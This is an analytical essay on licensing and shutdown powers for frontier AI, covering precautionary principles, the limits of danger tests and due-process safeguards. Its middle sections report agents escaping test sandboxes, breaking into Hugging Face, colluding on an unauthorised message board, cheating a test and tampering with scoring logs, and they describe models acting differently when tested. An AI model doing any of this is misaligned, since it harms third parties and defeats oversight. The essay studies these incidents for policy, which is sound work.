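When nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster, officials cannot do Mossman's calculation. Precautionary principles offer guidance for such cases but vary greatly in strength. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one excuse for doing nothing but does not require any particular action. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners wrote in 1998, goes further and puts the burden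 of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity, as licensing does.

The Law & Liberty essay *AI's Future* attacks a 2023 proposal for AI licensing by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as an application of the stronger principle. It argues that the principle refutes itself, because slowing innovation also creates risks. AI helped to find Covid vaccines, and it might help against climate change or hostile armies. The essay adds that officials are blamed for approving a harmful product but hear few complaints for blocking a useful one, since people don't miss a company that never existed. Steadman saw the same imbalance in psychiatry.

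The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known version of this objection to the strong precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A rule against any step that might cause serious harm forbids both regulating and failing to regulate, because either might cause serious harm. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. He still proposed a narrower principle for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, with attention to what the precautions cost.

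The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), also limited the principle, using conditions from John Rawls. He argued that it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome when three things are true:

- Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities.
- The people deciding care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option already guarantees.
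- The other options could end in ways they cannot accept.

He added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, so that officials cannot ban something merely because they can imagine it ending the world.

Frontier AI fits the first and third conditions fairly well. People disagree about whether loss of control is a realistic outcome. The second condition is the hardest to meet, because many people care greatly about the medicines and wealth that AI might bring. How much they could lose depends on the restraint. If a regulator delays one model for two months while others remain on sale, the public loses little and Gardiner's argument is strong. If the state stops all frontier development for many years, the public could lose a great deal, and a supporter would have to argue from the probability of disaster instead.

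In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel answers Sunstein with a consistency test, under which a version of the principle must not forbid the precaution it recommends. If the mere possibility of catastrophe were enough reason to stop AI, the same standard would also forbid stopping, because stopping might lead to a catastrophe too, for instance by letting a reckless government take the lead. Steel would ask for better evidence until the principle supports only one course. He also expects officials to choose the effective precaution with the fewest harmful side effects. His approach avoids Sunstein's paradox, but it makes the quality of the evidence decisive, and for AI that evidence comes largely from tests.

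### How good are the danger tests?

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. This matters for safety because a model that can work alone for days has more chance to do harm unnoticed. In May 2026, METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level. METR could tell that such models had passed a certain point, but not by how much.

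Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. The best model scored 0.83 on the same scale used for violence predictions, where 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.92. In the same year, OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research trained the model o3 to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and the rate in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this reasoning itself made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory.

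A test provides stronger evidence when it finds a dangerous ability than when it finds none. A model that breaks into a computer during a test can certainly break into computers. The step from that ability to actual harm is uncertain, and most false alarms will arise there. When a test finds no dangerous ability, the examiner may have asked the wrong questions, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved well.

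Evaluators and developers also disagree about what results mean, as Anthropic and the government did over Fable 5's safeguards. Outsiders can rarely settle such disputes because the developer controls the evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that, to investigate an incident properly, independent researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete records of what they did, interview staff and search the training data. Government testers also have limited resources. According to Rasser, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had carried out more than 40 evaluations by July 2026, with about 30 staff and about $30 million in total since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends.

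### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

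OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spend six days on its premises examining what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheats, and also tried to tamper with its logs.

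The agents apparently did not set out to cause damage. Fortune reported in July that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. At least one agent refused to take part and called what another was doing malicious.

The Law & Liberty essay had doubted that AI could be a serious threat, because a machine would have no reason to be malevolent and a very intelligent one would not blunder into a disaster. The agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers because doing so helped them get a high score. This shows that a system can do harm without ill will or stupidity, though it does not show that a more capable system would destroy anything larger.

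On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work on its most capable models.

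### Has a developer now done wrong?

Hugging Face faced a real attack on its systems from an OpenAI test it had not agreed to take part in. Critics of licensing can therefore no longer say that frontier developers have harmed nobody. Courts deal with this kind of harm every day, so the company could be compensated.

There is substantial evidence that OpenAI was careless. CyberScoop reported that the behaviour behind the breach had first appeared in OpenAI's research systems in May, more than two months earlier, and that the company called the incident a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intend) as much as of security. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments. The blogger Simon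 Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel its credentials and found that they had already been cancelled.

OpenAI claims in its technical report that the monitoring on its commercial products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This reassures customers, but it suggests that the company had suitable monitoring and was not using it where its most capable models worked with reduced safeguards.

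Ignored warnings are classic evidence of negligence. OpenAI would have some defence in court, because a test of hacking ability measures little if the model refuses to hack, so testers have to lower its safeguards. But a company that removes one protection for good reason ought to strengthen the others, and the attack went on for days.

The public evidence is also limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, so they could not independently examine the weeks of warning signs, which matter most to a finding of negligence. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of the investigators' report criticised OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

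The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic provide little evidence of how other developers behave. A company whose agents have never left its own computers can still object that a licence would restrain it though it has done no wrong. It would have a harder time claiming that the danger is imaginary, since two of the leading companies failed to contain their own agents within a few months. The incidents are good evidence for requiring every frontier developer to secure its tests, monitor its agents and report escapes, because those duties address the failures that happened. They are weaker evidence for requiring approval before release, because the model mainly responsible for the breach had not been released and such a rule would not have prevented it.

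### Does the breach make a catastrophe more likely?

The breach does not show how likely a catastrophe is. The agents had been asked to hack as part of a test, and their safeguards were lower than usual. Nothing in the investigators' main findings suggests that the agents wanted to survive, spread or gain power for its own sake. People stopped the attack once they noticed it.

The Hugging Face breach provides evidence of several things that a loss of control would require. Agents went outside their instructions to reach a goal, hundreds of them cooperated without permission, and some tried to falsify records. Their developer did not notice in time. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face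 attack surprised me*, called the breach "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one.

How far the breach should change someone's mind depends on what they believed before. Suppose that such an incident is three times as likely if AI will eventually escape control as if it will not. Someone who had put the chance of escape at 1 percent should now put it at about 3 percent, and has much more reason to support restraint. Someone who had put it at one in a million should now put it at about three in a million, and can reasonably remain unworried. The factor of three is a guess, and people will disagree about it as well as about the starting probability.

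Later incidents, or their absence, may be harder to interpret. The investigators could read the agents' messages and reasoning, which the agents had made little effort to hide. If more capable agents learn to conceal such behaviour, a year without a reported breach could mean that developers have improved their security or that they no longer detect breaches.

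## What limits would a fair licensing or shutdown power need?

An official with good evidence that a model is dangerous can still stop it for a bad reason. He might dislike the company's owner, or what its chatbot says about the president, and let a friendlier company release something just as dangerous. Better tests would not prevent this, because he would still choose whom to test and when to act.

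### Power that an official might never abuse

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit held that a slave whose master is kind and leaves him alone is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked and the slave has to keep him in a good mood. Pettit called this domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, meaning that nothing forces it to take the other's interests into account.

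A licensing official could have this kind of power over a developer without refusing anyone unfairly. Suppose a company's next release depends on a Secretary who publishes no criteria and gives no reasons. The company would have reason to stop criticising the administration, and perhaps to change how its model answers questions about the Secretary. Users would get more guarded answers from the chatbot without learning why, and a court would have no order to overturn.

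Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think people's freedom depends on how probable interference is, not on whether it is merely possible. If they are right, a licensor with a long, clean record is a small threat, and much depends on how officials have behaved, but Pettit would not accept a clean record as a defence.

But he argued that a law can restrict people without dominating them if they can contest how officials apply it. For that, he said, officials must decide on grounds that others can dispute, and people must have a way to raise the dispute and an impartial forum to hear it. A licensing statute could meet all three conditions.

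### How officials used their discretion in 2026

Nobody has shown that Commerce restricted Anthropic's models to punish the company, but the suspicion is reasonable. Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to have "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building—forever". Hegseth did not issue the order, so his remark is weak evidence of Lutnick's motive, but it does show that a senior official saw the two disputes as one.

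Officials also intervened with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, which limited its June release of GPT-5.6 to partners they had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. They sent OpenAI a request but gave Anthropic an order backed by a threat of prosecution. Hostility could explain the difference, but so could Anthropic's earlier refusal of a request.

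Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which partly cleared Mythos 5, left him wide discretion. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he credited Anthropic with committing to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without saying what that involved. He also reserved the right to change the licence requirements again if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. A company that receives such a letter has reason to keep officials happy even after they lift most of the restrictions.

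The voluntary framework is no clearer. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not make it public. hightechir's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out that the cyberattack test used to decide which models are covered is classified, so a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. Officials have a good reason to keep the questions secret, because developers could train models to do well or badly on them. But officials could still publish what happens to a model that reaches a given score.

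The Cato Institute argues that any president could use such loose powers against a company whose model seemed "too woke" or seemed to spread misinformation. It notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, also intends to pursue ideological bias in AI as a deceptive practice. The breach is a legitimate reason to investigate, but Cato worries that the same agency could use both matters to pressure one company.

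Legion was able to sue over the June order, but export law closes the usual route for challenging one. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most export-control decisions from the general law that lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers, but this is much harder to prove. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile maker, argued that officials had exceeded their powers when the Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist, and in 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, examined the same exemption in an earlier export law and concluded that it was unnecessary and that Congress should repeal it.

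### The developer's power over everyone else

In April 2026 Anthropic shared its first Mythos model with a limited group of companies and institutions, saying it was too good at finding security flaws for wider release, according to Fortune (2026). That may have been wise, but it meant a private company decided which organisations could look for holes in their software first, and anyone left out had nowhere to appeal.

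Pettit thought private power could dominate people too. Customers who dislike a developer's decisions can buy from another company, but people whom a model might kill cannot opt out of the danger. If the developer may release the model whenever it likes, those people depend on its good will, much as the developer depends on the Secretary's.

The government also worries about depending on developers. According to Just Security, a presidential memorandum on AI and national security, issued a week before the Anthropic letter, tells agencies to ensure that no company can switch off an AI system that American forces rely on, or significantly change one without the government's knowledge and approval. Commerce then made Anthropic cut off allied governments that were using Mythos to protect critical infrastructure.

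The state's power needs tighter limits than a developer's, because the state can imprison people and has no competitor. But abolishing the licensor would not limit the developer's power. People concerned about both powers therefore have reason to want a licensor that is accountable to someone outside it.

### Amodei's proposal

Two days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that does not meet high safety standards. The power would apply only to risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" and left the details to a separate framework.

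In that framework, Anthropic (2026) offers lawmakers a choice of safeguards. One would make the agency sue for a restriction rather than impose it directly. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency could act only if the developer had not published a required report, the independent evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The framework would also require officials to treat equally capable models alike.

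Barring the agency from using its own judgment would probably do the most to prevent favouritism, because a hostile Secretary could not simply declare a model dangerous. But it would transfer much of the power to evaluators, whom developers would normally choose. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Even then, officials who learned of a danger from a spy or, as in June, from one of the developer's partners would have to wait for an assessment to confirm it. This rule would have kept Fable 5 online during the 18 days that users went without it, which would have been a benefit if the flaw was trivial but a danger if it was grave.

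Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Two parts of the framework count against that accusation. It would cover only developers with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending, so most new competitors would be exempt, and following its rules would not protect a developer from lawsuits. The bar on the agency's own judgment is more convenient for Anthropic, which is one of the developers it would protect.

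### Seven safeguards

The law on detention, the censorship cases and the proposals of 2026 suggest that a fair power to license or shut down models would meet these conditions:

- The legislature has authorised the power for this purpose.
- Officials publish their criteria before they apply them.
- They give the developer written reasons.
- They need stronger evidence for a more severe restraint.
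- An independent body reviews each decision promptly.
- Every order expires on a set date unless officials justify renewing it.
- The developer knows what it must do to get permission back.

Several of these limits come from Ashworth and Zedner's work on detention. They want the state to bear the burden of proof, use the least restrictive measure that will work, and submit long restraints to regular independent review. They also hold that procedure should match the severity of the restraint. By that principle, a two-week delay to a software release would not need all the protections of a detention hearing.

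For AI, this could mean that credible evidence of a substantial risk would justify holding a model back for a few days. To keep it off the market for months, officials would have to show that such a risk is more likely than not. Dissolving a company or barring someone from the field would require the clear and convincing evidence that American courts demand for detention, and prison would require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

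Officials may object that some of their reasons are secret. In a 2009 case on control orders against terrorism suspects, Britain's House of Lords held that a suspect must learn enough about the allegations to give his lawyers effective instructions, even if the underlying intelligence stays secret. A developer could receive a similar summary, and some of its staff could get security clearance to see the rest.

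Written reasons also matter because favouritism is hard to detect from the pattern of decisions. Six developers submitting three models each would produce only 18 decisions a year, too few for outsiders to distinguish bias from chance. Just Security suggested that Commerce could end speculation about its motives by explaining the threat, what would remove it, and whether other models might have the same weakness. The company would then know how to remove the threat and would not have to guess what would please the Secretary.

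### How much procedure the US Constitution requires

The Constitution forbids the federal government to take liberty or property without due process of law, and the protection extends to companies. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court explained how to decide what process is due. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing a questionnaire and medical reports. He argued that they should have given him a hearing first, as the Court had required in 1970 before officials cut off welfare payments. The Court ruled against him by six votes to two, after weighing three things:

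- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of extra safeguards.

Eldridge lost largely because written medical reports are fairly reliable and because he could get a full hearing later and recover the missed payments if he won.

A developer, by contrast, would probably never recover the income it lost to a mistaken shutdown, and mistakes are likely when the facts are technical and disputed. In June, a day or two of written argument might have settled whether other models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. But the government could also have a very strong interest in acting fast. The *Mathews* test therefore favours some exchange of evidence before any order that can wait, and a hearing soon after any order that cannot.

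The exchange can be brief. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Court held that before dismissing certain public employees, officials must tell them the charges, explain the evidence and let them reply. A full hearing can come later. Anthropic got part of this in its talks with officials before Lutnick's letter, though it says they described the evidence only verbally.

*Mathews* protects only what a person already has a right to. A licence holder has a protected interest, but an applicant whom officials may refuse at their discretion may not. Mark and Scher regard due process as a negligible obstacle to AI licensing, but they advise lawmakers to specify what "entitlement" a developer has and when it begins. For example, a statute could require the agency to approve any model that meets the published criteria.

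The test is also designed to catch honest mistakes, so a more careful hearing before the same Secretary will not help if that Secretary wants to punish a critic. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Court let a Wisconsin medical board both investigate a doctor and decide whether to suspend his licence. An AI law could therefore satisfy the Constitution and still leave developers dependent on one official's good faith.

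### Four powers against the checklist

The table applies the seven safeguards to the June letter, the AI Kill Switch Act, a standing pre-approval scheme and the European Commission's powers. The pre-approval example is American drug law, one of the models that Mark and Scher suggest, because the summary of the Sanders and Casar bill does not say how an applicant could appeal.

| Safeguard | June 2026 letter | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Pre-approval modelled on drug law | European Commission |
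|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority in statute | Export law, with doubtful fit | Yes, if enacted | Yes, if enacted | Yes |
| Published criteria | None for AI models | List of incidents, some vague | Listed grounds for refusal | General tests, weaker for withdrawal than for risk reduction |
| Reasons | None | To Congress, but not expressly to the company | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence required | Not stated | Not stated | Applicant must show safety | No heavier burden for harsher measures |
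| Independent review | Courts, on narrow grounds | D.C. Circuit, with no deadline for a ruling | Agency hearing, then an appeals court | EU courts |
| Time limit | None | None on an order | 180 days for the agency's first decision | None on a withdrawal |
| Route back | Licence application, with no stated conditions | None stated | Fix the problems and apply again | Not stated after withdrawal |

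The June letter does worst. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, a company can ask the Under Secretary to reconsider some of the bureau's decisions, but it is unclear whether an "is informed" letter is one of them. Even if it is, the appeal would not be independent, because the Under Secretary is Kessler, who defended the letter before Congress. When a Republican congressman questioned the bureau's policies at that hearing, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", according to S&P Global (2026). But published rules would also tell developers, before anyone releases a model, which risks officials care about.

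The Kill Switch Act has a clearer legal basis and better access to a court. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives does not require a company to ask the Secretary to reconsider before it sues. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, so a reviewer could check the evidence and the company could restart the model. The bill's main weakness is that its orders do not expire. A company that fixed its model in the third week would have missed the 48-hour deadline for asking the Secretary to reconsider, and after 60 days it could no longer go to court. An expiry date and a right to apply for release would solve this without weakening the emergency power.

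Drug law does best in the table, but it is slow. The regulator usually aims to finish a standard review in ten months, compared with the 30 days of early access in Trump's executive order. It rarely issues a formal refusal and normally sends a letter listing what is wrong, so the company learns how to get approval but has little to appeal. Mark and Scher think that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. A faster scheme would need more staff, or a rule that a model may go ahead if officials miss their deadline. Such a rule would stop officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it would let dangerous models through if the agency were overwhelmed.

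Developers have fuller rights to be heard when the Commission uses its powers. Article 94 of the AI Act gives them the protections of the EU's 2019 law on market surveillance. Officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case they can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The company can also go to the EU courts, but the measure stays in force unless the judges suspend it. Because the Commission both investigates and decides, as the Wisconsin medical board did, much depends on how quickly the courts act.

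### Acting before a hearing

American courts have long let officials act before holding a hearing in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could seize and destroy food it considered rotten without first hearing from the owner, who could sue afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court upheld a law that let federal officials halt a mine at once if it put the public in immediate danger. The law set a fairly specific standard and entitled owners who asked for temporary relief to an answer within five days.

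But a later hearing has to come soon enough to matter. New York suspended a harness racing trainer, John Barchi, for 15 days after a test found a drug in one of his horses. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but it found a violation of due process because the law did not guarantee a prompt ruling and he could have served the whole suspension before getting one. The June order lasted 18 days and ended before any judge had ruled on it.

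A hearing before a shutdown can be dangerous because it gives attackers time to use a flaw and may draw their attention to it. But officials who benefit from calling something an emergency will be tempted to do so too often, and a mistaken shutdown can hurt the public as well as the company. Some partners were using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own defences when it went offline.

The longer a judge takes to review a shutdown order, the more evidence officials should need to issue it. Suppose a model produces $10 million of benefit a day and, if it is dangerous, would cause $1 billion of damage before anyone could hold a hearing. If a judge reviews the order after 3 days, stopping a safe model costs $30 million, so the order is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 3 percent. If the review takes 18 days, the cost rises to $180 million and the chance must be above about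 15 percent.

Officials could abuse a low standard by issuing one short order after another against the same company. A statute could require new evidence, and a higher standard of proof, for each renewal. It could also let a company claim damages, even a token sum, for an unlawful order. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that a claim for a single dollar can keep a case alive after the challenged conduct has stopped, so officials could not end the case just by lifting the order.

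Under *Freedman*, a temporary ban may only keep things as they are. That rule supports holding back a model that nobody is using yet, but not switching off one that millions of people already use. To switch off a widely used model before a hearing, officials should have to show a more immediate danger. They have the best reason to act before a hearing when a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that may be dangerous, because a hearing the next day would come too late.

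American surveillance law offers a model for review that does not depend on the target suing. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent without a warrant, but must apply to a special court within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance has to stop. Under a similar rule, Commerce would have had to defend its order of 12 June before a judge by 19 June. Anthropic's new classifier was not ready by then, so the judge would have had to decide how dangerous the unfixed flaw was, using evidence the government has never published.
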